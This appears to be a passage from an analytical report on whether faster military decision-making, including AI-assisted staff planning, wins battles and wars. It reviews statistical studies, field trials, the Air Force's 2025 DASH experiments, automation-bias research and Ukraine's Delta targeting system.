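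Biddle found that standard measures of national power predicted winners little better than a coin toss. He could test force employment only indirectly, because the standard datasets left it out. Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz (2012) later coded it directly for a set of twentieth-century wars and found that armies using the modern system won more often. Such coders rely on histories written after the event, in which a beaten army tends to look badly deployed. Biddle's theory also covers only conventional fighting on land, so it has little bearing on insurgencies or missile defense.

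### Dupuy's battle records

The main database of battles came from Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel whose research organization compiled it for the Army. The Dupuy Institute reports that the ratio of forces did not predict success well in two collections of battles, one covering the Second World War.

Dupuy used a multiplier, the "combat effectiveness value", to account for what troop and weapon counts leave out. The Dupuy Institute's *What Makes Up Combat Power?* (2017) lists 14 ingredients, from morale and training to logistics and culture. The value combines initiative, momentum, leadership and surprise into a single number, so nobody can tell from it how much each contributes.

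Dupuy also tended to work backwards from results. At Antietam in 1862, the Union general George McClellan had 89,000 men and the Confederate general Robert E. Lee had 39,000. According to the Dupuy Institute, Dupuy gave the Union an advantage of 1.4 to 1 in combat power after allowing for Lee's defensive position. Lee held the field anyway, and Dupuy attributed such results to generalship. He scored Lee 10 and Joseph Hooker 5 for Chancellorsville, which Lee won while outnumbered, but scored Lee 8 for Gettysburg, which Lee lost two months later. Lee may well have been twice as good a general as Hooker, but scores derived from the results of battles can't explain those results.

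Rotte and Schmidt's *On the Production of Victory* (2002) examined which factors were associated with victory in battles from 1600 to 1973. It found that larger numbers remained crucial throughout, and that leadership, morale and surprise still mattered despite better weapons. The result for surprise is probably the best statistical evidence that speed matters, since surprising an enemy means acting before he is ready. However, the historians who rated surprise and morale knew who had won, which may have influenced their ratings. An attacker can also achieve surprise without hurrying. Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), a study of battles since 1914, found that surprise usually came from deception.

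Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, left out these subjective ratings. They used Dupuy's twentieth-century battles and measured the outcome as the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's, so they didn't have to decide who won. In 1984 Army historians had checked 159 entries in Dupuy's database, from eight battles, and judged 67 percent of them wrong. The Army then revised the database twice. Biddle and Long removed duplicate battles, leaving 381, and 223 of those had enough information to use.

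Numbers of troops, tanks and aircraft made no statistically significant difference to the casualty ratio, but education did. An attacker with 60 percent of the two sides' combined schooling per person lost about 11 percent fewer soldiers for each defender lost than an attacker with half. An attacker with more recent coups than its opponent lost about 50 percent more. Both figures assume that the regression used natural logarithms. Rotte and Schmidt may have found a larger role for numbers because they counted wins instead of casualties and included more than 200 earlier battles.

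The model explained 42 percent of the variation in casualty ratios with its measures of culture, but only 8 percent without them. Those measures were crude labels based on each country's main religion, and the two that mattered most covered American attacks on Japanese and North Korean forces and Israeli attacks on Arab ones. Biddle and Long acknowledge that something about those countries made a large difference, but that it may not have been culture. An advocate of speed could suggest that Israeli officers acted sooner, and the regression does not rule that out.

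The result for coups is also weaker evidence against the importance of speed than it looks. Biddle and Long explain that rulers who fear their own officers often divide the chain of command and stop units from talking to each other. These measures presumably slow decisions, so some of the model's estimated harm from bad relations between rulers and officers could come from delay. Faster software might then help a little, but it would not make rulers trust their officers.

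### Who wins wars

Scholars who study whole wars statistically have argued most about democracy. Their argument is relevant to speed because democracies usually debate before they fight, while a dictator can decide overnight. Reiter and Stam (1998), in *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory*, asked whether democracies win because they fight better or because they are more careful about starting wars. Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, reports that the pair's 2002 book on wars since 1815 found strong support for the second explanation. Elected leaders risk losing office if they lose a war, and a free press and frank generals give them a better idea of their chances. If this is right, taking time to decide whether to fight can help a country win.

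The book's main model predicts whether a country won or lost a war, using 197 cases that each cover one country in one war. When Desch (2002) reran it in *Democracy and Victory*, a country that had started the war was about 35 percentage points more likely to win, with other factors held at their averages. This advantage may come from choosing the enemy and the moment rather than from striking first, and the government may have spent a year deciding to start the war.

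Desch argued that democracy hardly mattered, but his comparison of it with military power is misleading. For a country that started a war, one more point on the democracy scale raised the chance of winning by less than three percentage points, while one more unit of military power had an effect about 55 times larger. The democracy scale has 21 points, whereas one unit of power is the difference between having none of the combatants' total strength and having all of it. Five more points on the democracy scale would help about as much as an extra nine percentage points of the total strength.

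Desch's criticism of the cases was stronger. Britain, Israel and the United States supplied about 56 percent of the cases involving the most democratic countries, so the model's results may reflect something peculiar to these three. Desch also reviewed 75 wars and excluded 54 as unfair tests, for example because one side was much stronger. The more democratic side won 12 of the remaining 21, which is not much better than chance.

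Other scholars have further weakened the case that democracy helps states win wars. Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, found that the link between democracy and victory lost statistical significance once he included draws. He also showed that President Lyndon Johnson's senior officials chose to escalate in Vietnam even though they expected a long and costly stalemate. Their deliberation produced an accurate forecast but did not prevent a bad decision. Henderson and Bayer, in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, found that military capabilities had the largest effect on victory, followed by wealth and then democracy.

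Most of these datasets count a war as a win for the side that better achieved its military goals by the war's end. Reiter defends this rule because long-term benefits are hard to agree on. He points out that the Iraq War looked like a success for the United States in December 2003 and a disaster in 2005. The rule is sensible, but some "wins" in these studies may have been political failures.

Reiter and Stam's model also includes strategy, its closest variable to tempo. It uses Stam's classification of each side's strategy as maneuver, attrition or punishment. In maneuver, an army tries to break up the enemy's forces by moving quickly, instead of wearing them down. Strategy had large effects in the model, though they depended on the terrain. Biddle and Long call the strategy classifications subjective, and some are hard to make. Germany, for example, invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with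 a plan for rapid maneuver and ended up in a war of attrition. If a coder tends to record fast plans as maneuver when they work and as attrition when they stall, maneuver will look more effective than it is.

Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies* (2020) compares armies in 250 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Armies from countries that treated some ethnic groups as second-class citizens fought worse and had more desertions, which fits Boyd's emphasis on trust. *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) examines why democracies seem less likely to win the longer a war lasts. That would give democracies good reason to want a short war, but a war can be short without quick decisions throughout, as Germany's slow planning for the 1940 campaign showed.

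### Political will and unequal stakes

Skeptics often say that political will matters more than speed. Testing this claim requires defining will as how much a side will endure for a particular aim before giving it up, and then estimating it from evidence that does not depend on who won. People often conclude that North Vietnam had more will than the United States only because it outlasted the United States, but the same reasoning could be used to explain the outcome of any war.

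Andrew Mack argued in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) that when a great power fights a small country, the small country's survival may be at stake, but the great power's is not. The weaker side therefore has reason to accept terrible losses, while politicians and voters on the stronger side begin to ask whether the war is worth the trouble. The stronger side can lose without suffering a military defeat. An observer can judge these stakes at least roughly before the fighting starts.

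Desch also used unequal stakes to explain Israel's military record. Israel did well in 1948 and 1967, when its survival was at stake, and badly in Lebanon in 1982 and against the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987. But the later conflicts also involved a different kind of fighting, so unequal stakes may not be the whole explanation.

Ivan Arreguín-Toft tested Mack's argument in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), using about 200 conflicts in which one side was much stronger in troops and population. The stronger side won about 71 percent of them, but its success rate fell over time. The French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), a reading note on the book, gives the figures:

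| Period | Conflicts | Stronger side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 80% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 49% |

Mack's theory does not easily explain this trend, because a much stronger state should have had less at stake in every period. Arreguín-Toft instead compared the two sides' strategies. The stronger side won about 77 percent of the time when both sides fought directly, army against army, or both fought indirectly, for instance with guerrilla warfare on one side and attacks on civilians on the other. It won only about 37 percent of the time when one side fought directly and the other indirectly.

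He argues that a weak army that avoids open battle can drag out the war until the stronger side tires of it. In such a war, quick decisions help mainly if they let the stronger side find an enemy who is hiding. The classification is rough, since many armies change their methods during a war. Ending colonial rule also became much more popular after 1945, which could have helped weaker sides whatever strategy they chose.

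Patricia Sullivan focused on the stronger side's aims. A great power can destroy an army or seize territory by force alone, but it needs the other side's cooperation to get a government to change its policies or insurgents to stop fighting. According to her Scholars Strategy Network profile, *Patricia L. Sullivan*, interventions by major powers lasted an average of 15 months and succeeded 75 percent of the time when force alone could achieve the aim. When success depended on the other side's compliance, they lasted an average of 36 months and succeeded less than half the time.

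Sullivan studied 122 wars and interventions since the Second World War in which one of five major powers fought a weaker opponent. Her model got 80 percent of the outcomes right, according to the University of Georgia's *power play*. It gave the Soviet Union a 7 percent chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93 percent chance in the 1991 Gulf War. Someone who knew only the type of aim could probably guess right somewhat more than half the time, so the 80 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds. Still, governments often announce their aims before they fight, so Sullivan's approach is less circular than inferring will from the result. It works less well when the aims change, as in Iraq in 2003, where the United States overthrew the government by force within weeks and then needed millions of Iraqis to cooperate.

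### Bombing as coercion

Robert Pape studied how bombing affects an enemy's willingness to hold out. *Bombing to Win* (1996) covers 33 air campaigns between 1917 and 1991. Pape described the choice facing the government under attack as

$$R = B\,p(B) - C\,p(C)$$

B is what the government would keep by holding out, and p(B) is the chance that holding out will work. C is what the government would lose by holding out, and p(C) is the chance of that loss. The government gives in when R falls below zero.

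Suppose a government values a province at 100, thinks it has a 60 percent chance of keeping it, and expects to suffer 30 in damage. R is then (0.6 × 100) − 30 = 30, so it keeps fighting. If the attacker bombs cities until the expected damage rises to 50, R falls to 10 and the government still fights. If the attacker instead cripples the army in the province, so that the chance of keeping it falls to 20 percent, R becomes 20 − 30 = −10 and the government gives in. But if the government believes its survival is at stake and values that at 500, R is 100 − 30 = 70, and it keeps fighting even with a 20 percent chance. This may be one reason Iran held out in 2026.

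Faster targeting can increase damage or reduce the enemy's chance of success, depending on what the bombs hit, but it does not reduce the value of what the enemy is defending. Pape concluded that bombing civilians rarely made governments give in, and that bombing worked best when it ruined the enemy's military plans.

John Warden, the Air Force colonel whose ideas shaped the 1991 air campaign, had more faith in speed. He wanted to strike an enemy's leaders, electricity and communications almost at once, before the enemy could recover. This resembles Boyd's idea of getting inside the enemy's decision loop. Pape found little evidence that attacks on leaders would win wars. Warden and Barry Watts both criticized Pape's book in the journal *Security Studies*, and Watts challenged both its evidence and its theory.

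Pape's results depend heavily on how he classified a few cases. Japan surrendered in August 1945, within days of two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack. Pape argued that its leaders gave in mainly because they could no longer defend the home islands, but a historian who gives more weight to the atomic bombs would count Japan's surrender in favor of bombing cities. Pape also credited air power with making Iraq willing to leave Kuwait before the ground war of 1991, although the coalition still had to fight to drive the Iraqi army out. A list of bombing campaigns also leaves out governments that gave in to a threat before any bombs fell.

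In a 2001 paper, Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested Pape's main idea on cases from 1917 to 1999. Like Pape, they found that bombing was more likely to succeed when the enemy's military was vulnerable, and that civilian vulnerability made no clear difference.

The Kosovo war of 1999 fits Pape's theory less well. Serbia gave in after 78 days of NATO bombing, although its army in Kosovo had lost few tanks. Scholars disagree about whether damage inside Serbia, the threat of a ground invasion or the loss of Russian support persuaded Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević. NATO's air commander complained that allied governments took too long to approve targets. Faster approval might have shortened the war, but only if the delayed targets mattered to Milošević.

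## Field trials, exercises and wargames

A trial can compare, at least roughly, an army that has faster information with a matching army that doesn't. Historians can't make that comparison from any real war. Since the 1990s the US military has tried it with ground brigades, fighter pilots and, most recently, planning staffs using AI.

Some trials measured how long a staff took to produce a plan, and others assessed whether the plan could work. A few pitted the staff against an opponent who could react, and recorded who won. Producing a good plan quickly doesn't guarantee a win, because the enemy may guess it.

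### Force XXI, 1997

In March 1997 the US Army tested a computerized brigade at the National Training Center in the Mojave Desert as part of Force XXI, its program to connect units by digital networks. The computers were supposed to show soldiers where friendly and enemy units were, so that the brigade could inflict more losses, take fewer and operate at a higher tempo. The brigade fought the center's resident opposing force, which had also fought ordinary brigades there, so testers could compare its results with theirs.

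The Pentagon's test office found no gain on any of the three counts, according to an Associated Press (1997) report on its review. The exercise involved 6,000 soldiers and 900 computerized vehicles. The computers often malfunctioned, and dozens of contractors had to live with the troops to keep the computers running. Digital maps should have helped soldiers avoid shooting their own side, but the brigade had 32 simulated friendly-fire deaths, compared with 28 in the three previous exercises combined. A division spokesman replied that the reviewers had missed the point, because the exercise was an experiment that nobody was supposed to pass or fail.

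*Battlefield Automation* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, says the Army's own testers also found no significant improvement over ordinary brigades. Two other Army analyses were more favorable. One used the desert data to model how the brigade would have done if it had relied more on its digital information. The other used a division-level experiment in November 1997, in which command posts fought a simulated battle without combat units in the field. Simulated tank crews did not have to wait for contractors to fix their computers. GAO called the evidence as a whole inconclusive because the gains appeared in simulations and not in the desert.

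GAO also described a bottleneck inside the headquarters, where the Army's main command systems could not update one another automatically. When one system showed that a friendly unit had moved, someone had to type the new position into the artillery and air defense systems or send them a message. Setting up each system's database took 12 to 15 weeks and required help from civilian engineers.

The main weakness of the desert trial is that it tested prototypes with one brigade over two weeks. It is good evidence that a new network can fail to help, but we can infer little from it about a mature one. A later version of the same equipment, known as Blue Force Tracking, was popular with American troops during the invasion of Iraq.

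### The Stryker brigade

The Army's next networked unit did much better. A 2005 RAND study compared the first Stryker brigade, which rode in wheeled armored vehicles connected by a digital network, with ordinary light infantry brigades. Each had to capture a defended mock town in exercises at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The light brigades typically suffered about ten casualties for each one they inflicted, and the Stryker brigade suffered about one. Its commander also planned the main attack in a few hours, while the light brigades usually took a day or more.

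The Stryker brigade did much better, but the network was only one of its advantages. It also had armored vehicles, more infantry and its own reconnaissance squadron. Nobody can tell from one exercise how much of the improvement came from faster decisions and how much came from having more soldiers and armored vehicles.

RAND (2007) later compared three units that served in the same part of northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005. The 101st Airborne Division had few digital links, while the two Stryker brigades that followed it had full networks. This comparison was closer to real war but less fair, because the 101st was a whole division and arrived before the insurgency had gathered strength, while each Stryker brigade had far fewer troops and faced a more dangerous enemy.

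According to Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005), a leaked Army report on the first Stryker brigade in Iraq listed problems with the speed of its command systems, overheating, maintenance, and getting the systems to work together.

### Link 16 in air combat

The best trial evidence that faster information helps comes from a US Air Force test of a data link called Link 16. The Air Force flew more than 12,000 sorties for the test in the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress. F-15 fighters fought mock battles, guided by a large radar aircraft. Some F-15s had only voice radio, so their pilots had to listen to descriptions of where everyone was and work out the overall picture in their heads. The others also had Link 16, which showed everyone's position on a cockpit screen.

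Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues reported in a 2005 study for RAND that F-15s with Link 16 destroyed about two and a half times as many enemy aircraft for each loss as F-15s without it. RAND rounds this up to "almost threefold" in its description of the study. The fights ranged from two aircraft against two to eight against sixteen, by day and by night.

This result deserves a good deal of weight because the trial was large, changed one main thing at a time, pitted pilots against real aircraft, and measured who shot down whom. It did not show why Link 16 helped so much. The RAND team tried to explain this by interviewing experienced pilots and building a computer model. Their explanation was that pilots with Link 16 shared a better picture of the fight, so they could decide sooner and use better tactics. The team was working for a Pentagon office that promoted networked warfare, but the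 kill ratios came from the Air Force's earlier trial, independently of that office.

The explanation is plausible, but Link 16 changed how much the pilots knew as well as how soon they knew it, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of speed. The F-86's bubble canopy, which Boyd credited with helping American pilots over Korea, also changed both. The pilots with Link 16 made their own decisions to shoot, so the trial supports giving people better information sooner, not removing their approval. The Air Force also kept the opponents' capability the same throughout, so it didn't learn how much of the advantage would remain once an enemy learned to jam the link.

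### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, an exercise that cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people in the field and in simulations. It tested concepts including "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information would let American forces act too quickly for an enemy to respond coherently. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who later wrote the foreword to Brown's book, commanded the opposing Red force, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

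The American side, Blue, sent Red an ultimatum. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. He sent his orders by motorcycle courier, so Blue could not intercept them. Red fired more cruise missiles at once than the fleet's defenses could stop, and also attacked with small boats. Within minutes Red had sunk 16 ships by some accounts and 19 by others, including an aircraft carrier.

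The controllers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise, which Blue won. After the restart, the controllers restricted what Red could do, for example by telling it to expose some of its air defenses and not to attack certain troop-carrying aircraft. Van Riper gave up command of Red and complained that the exercise had become scripted.

Joint Forces Command replied that it had many concepts to test and thousands of troops waiting to practice landings on a fixed schedule, so it could not stop after a few days because the simulated fleet had been sunk. That is a reasonable defense of the restart, but Blue's later victory can't be evidence for rapid decisive operations if the controllers kept Red from resisting properly. The command acknowledged in its final report that the limits on Red had tightened until the ending was scripted. Red's success in the first round is also weak evidence,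 since defenders of the exercise have questioned whether the simulation treated Red's boats and missiles realistically.

In Millennium Challenge, which skeptics cite against the emphasis on speed, Van Riper's Red force won the first round by acting before Blue did. The round went much like Hughes's model of naval combat, in which the first volley can decide the battle. The episode does count against the assumption that the side with the faster network will move first. Red sent orders by motorcycle courier, which is slow, but the delay did it little harm because Red had chosen when to act.

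### AI planners at Nellis

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments in Las Vegas under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. A squadron based at nearby Nellis Air Force Base hosted them. Software companies and an Air Force team had about two weeks to write AI tools, and the organizers compared military staffs working in the usual way with the tools or with staffs that used them. Officials gave these results:

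| Sprint | Task | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | Decide how to deal with each unit or event | AI made decisions seven times faster | Error rates about equal |
| **Second (July)** | Choose weapons for each target | People: 3 plans in 16 minutes. AI: 10 plans in 8 seconds | Error rates about equal |
| **Third (September)** | Build plans using air, sea, space and cyber forces | People: about 19 minutes. AI: under a minute | People: 48% viable. Best AI tool: 97% viable |

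In the first sprint, American and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. With AI they dealt with twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the scenario with AI came second.

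The size of the gain in the second sprint depends on how it is measured. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, said the software made recommendations 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude's figures, which appear in the table, imply a factor of about 120. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divided the time by the number of plans and got a factor of 400.

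Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to read one tool's output. The software ranked its suggestions, so nobody had to read them all, but the officer's choice then depends a good deal on how well the software ranks them.

Accounts of the software's quality also differ in tone. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official article from September 2025, Henley said the software was as accurate as people. She also said that a single correction would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Claude told reporters that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the right sensor in particular weather, and so harder for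 a tired officer to catch than obvious ones. He expected people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

Only the third sprint produced a large gain in quality. The figures of 97 and 48 percent come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account from January 2026, and measure the share of plans that evaluators considered "viable and tactically valid". Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, explain that this essentially meant a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. A plan would fail if it sent a bomber farther than its fuel allowed, but it could pass even if any competent enemy would see it coming.

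The 97 percent figure is for the best tool. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that its makers had put all the data into a common format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The times of 19 minutes and one minute exclude this work. If the work took three hours and the tool saved 18 minutes on each plan, it would save time overall only after the tenth plan. That would suit a headquarters that plans all day with the same data, but not one whose data changes every hour.

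The human participants received about 20 pages of new material, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and had an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organizers also deliberately put them under stress. Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered the material, and that "the computer does not forget". Experienced planners working on a familiar problem would presumably score better than 48 percent. But people in real wars also face unfamiliar problems when they are tired, so the comparison is less unfair than it looks.

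One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good place to start. That figure was an impression rather than a score, and it doesn't contradict the 97 percent, because a workable plan can still need an officer to finish it. Getting from the problem to a finished plan therefore took longer than the software did.

The organizers could not fully simulate weather, so they added its effects by hand, for example by announcing an airfield closure. This gave the software fewer chances to repeat the kind of mistake Claude reported from the second sprint. None of the tools was ready for real operations, and drafting possible plans is only one of the 13 steps the Air Force lists for producing a plan that a force can carry out. If all the steps took equally long, completing one instantly would shorten the process by about 8 percent.

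The three sprints together are convincing evidence that AI can save a lot of time on this kind of staff work, and fair evidence that it can do so without more errors. The published results don't include whether the plans beat an opponent who was trying to defeat them. The Air Force has started to move in that direction. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a 2026 sprint that drew on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does. It gives no figures for the results, but quotes Ohlund as saying that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time".

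Richards and Arrington report that the Pentagon put similar software into service in June 2026 with the launch of Agent Network, one of Hegseth's flagship projects. The system turns incoming intelligence into options for commanders within seconds, but people choose the targets.

### Machines in a contest

AI has beaten a skilled person who was free to react. In August 2020, at the AlphaDogfight contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The program chose its own maneuvers and shots without human approval. It also always knew exactly where the other aircraft was, which isn't guaranteed with real sensors, and it made head-on gun attacks that American pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision. Even so, the result is direct evidence that machine speed can win an engagement in which everything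 happens within seconds.

AI has done less well in wargames about larger operations, but the evidence is thin. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 and call their evidence anecdotal. Officers on a staff course were planning for the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI assistant that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organizers at first discouraged the team from using it. As soon as the organizers allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution.

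The software's plan looked sensible but ignored limits on resources. The officers noticed this half an hour into play, yet one of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change course and nearly lost the game. Psychologists call this anchoring, or staying too close to the first answer one hears. A confident colonel with a bad first draft can anchor a team too, and one game isn't enough to tell whether anchoring happens more often with AI.

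Wilcox and Metcalf take a crisis exercise held on 1 July as proof of a broader claim, that software such as Donovan can't reason abductively. Student strategists responding to a Chinese cyberattack left Taiwan out of their proposals, and Donovan did not raise it. The claim has become less convincing since. The students had missed Taiwan too, and GPT-4o was already more than a year old at the time, so a current model might well have brought it up. Anchoring could remain a danger even as models improve, because people have more reason to trust a better model.

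### Do people check the machine?

The officer who defended Donovan's plan may have been showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. How common this is matters to both sides of the debate. The delay for human review is useful if reviewers catch the software's mistakes, but if they approve whatever it suggests, their approval takes time and adds little safety, as the Cipher Brief article argued.

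*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the question in a military setting. In each round, 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at a picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. Each person did five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the person could keep their first answer or switch. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as well tested or still in training.

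When an AI advised them, people with the least background in AI switched their answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent of the time for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI can lead people to trust it too much. However, half of the advice was correct, so switching was not necessarily a sign of bias. People also switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which had less time or worse pictures. This small effect fits the worry that pressure makes people defer to AI.

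Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier rounds, in which people could see enough to check the AI's advice. Across all of these rounds with AI advice, good or bad, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the public did so 9 percent of the time. In rounds where the AI was wrong, they estimated rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

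Most people did not make a mistake by following the machine, and future officers made that mistake less than half as often as civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, though they can't prove it. The cadets did the task in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at recognizing the aircraft, getting 77 percent right during practice against 52 percent for the public, although the estimates adjust for that. The results may not carry over to war, since no lives were at stake and the cadets were not yet officers.

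Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably much too high. Among the public, it represents 718 rejections, but the design would have produced only about 800 easier rounds with correct AI advice. If all 718 were real rejections, nearly nine people in ten must have answered wrong at first. The count more likely includes many people who were already right and kept their answer.

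Ignoring correct information from a machine can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser whose crew disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew had only minutes to decide, but faster approval would not have saved the airliner.

The results may also make reviewers look more careful than they would be with good software, because the advice in these experiments was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has watched a tool get 97 out of 100 plans right has little reason to check the next one closely, and neither experiment tested anyone in that position.

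## Ukraine and Gaza

In field trials, nobody dies and the enemy has only days to adapt. But Ukraine and Israel have used similar software for years against enemies with strong reasons to defeat it. Ukraine has used it mainly to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it, and Israel has used it mainly to find more targets to bomb.

### How Ukraine's kill chain works

Ukrainian troops run many of their strikes through Delta, a shared digital map that runs on phones, tablets and laptops. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* lists six stages: find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, engage, and assess the result.

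James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine, describes how Ukrainian units find and strike a target in Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. A reconnaissance drone streams video to Delta, where a program called Avengers scans it and flags a likely vehicle. A soldier decides what the picture shows and puts a marker on the map with the coordinates, time and image. Everyone nearby with permission sees the marker at once. The local commander, who often already has authority to strike, picks a weapon within range, such as a howitzer or a small attack drone. The reconnaissance crew keeps watching. After the strike, units add the result to the marker so that the next crew doesn't waste a drone on a wreck.

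*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes a Russian soldier sprinting along a tree line. A duty officer logged his position, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and video to drone teams in two other units.

Before the Delta software, scouts often had to write a report, pass it up the chain of command and wait. A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova how much time Delta saved. Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* (2026) gives another unit's figures. A deputy defense minister gave his own to Business Insider, in an interview that The Lowdown Blog (2025) reposted.

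| Who gave the figure | What they timed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Battalion chief of staff, Khartiia Corps (August 2026)** | From a unit's report to the first artillery rounds | At least 20 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| **8th Corps (March 2026)** | From a scout's report to an order | Up to 3 days | Minutes |
| **Yurii Myronenko, deputy minister (November 2025)** | From detecting a target to passing on its data | Up to 72 hours | About 2 minutes |

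All three figures come from people who use or promote the system. Going from 72 hours to two minutes would be a 2,160-fold gain, but 72 hours was the upper end, and Myronenko's measurement ends before anyone fires. The Khartiia officer's figure is more useful because it covers the time until a shot is fired, and it implies that strikes became four to seven times faster. The ministry's estimate for the manual method, 15 to 20 minutes or more, roughly agrees with his.

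Little of this gain came from taking people out of the decision. The ministry says a person still makes the final choice to strike. A typical strike by one small drone still takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Ukraine saved time by giving everyone the same record and delegating authority to local commanders, much as McChrystal did in Iraq. Andreasen writes that American soldiers still retype coordinates from one program into another, as they did in the Force XXI trials of 1997.

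Flight time may be the next bottleneck. A drone traveling at 100 kilometers an hour needs six minutes to cover ten kilometers. If the steps before launch take two minutes, doing them instantly would cut the total time by a quarter.

### The front and the supplies behind it

Delta had become the Ukrainian military's common system by the summer of 2025, but the Russian advance continued. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group, counted Russian gains of more than 4,000 square kilometers in both 2024 and 2025.

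Russia's advance nearly stopped in 2026. ISW estimated that Russia took about 140 square kilometers in October and lost 167 (Critical Threats, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026*, 2026). For November, it estimated a net Russian gain of less than 20 square kilometers (Al Jazeera, reprinted in Dominican Republic Post, *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine*, 2026). That gain is a small difference between two larger estimates: Russian troops entered about 232 square kilometers, and Ukrainian troops cleared about 214. Kostenko (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reports a net Russian loss for the same month, with Ukraine retaking 88 square kilometers.

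Ukraine's general staff put the number of Russians killed or seriously wounded at 54,400 in October and 68,104 in November, each a record. These are one army's counts of its enemy's casualties, so they may well be too high. *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* (Saillofest, 2026) found that since January 2025, months with heavier Russian losses have tended to bring smaller gains. CSIS estimated Ukraine's own casualties at 600,000 by December 2025, including 100,000 to 140,000 dead, according to Reader Supported News' *‘Time Is Not on Russia’s Side’*.

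In April 2024, while Congress was holding up American aid, the top US general in Europe testified that Russia was firing five shells for each Ukrainian one. No software could make up for the missing shells. Ukraine has since come to rely on drones. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, quotes former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that drones carry out more than 95 percent of Ukraine's strikes. *Defining Autonomy* puts the share at about 80 percent for both sides. Ukraine planned to build 7 million drones in 2026, up from 4 million the year before, according to Small Wars Journal.

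In *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls*, Fedorov explained to Petrov that shells still matter, but the older 155 mm type lacks the range to be useful when fired from outside the area enemy drones patrol.

ISW reports that Russia recruits fewer soldiers than it loses. Michael Kofman, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment who often visits the front, said in Hvylya's *15 Soldiers per Kilometer* that Russia had been unable to build substantial reserves by spring 2026.

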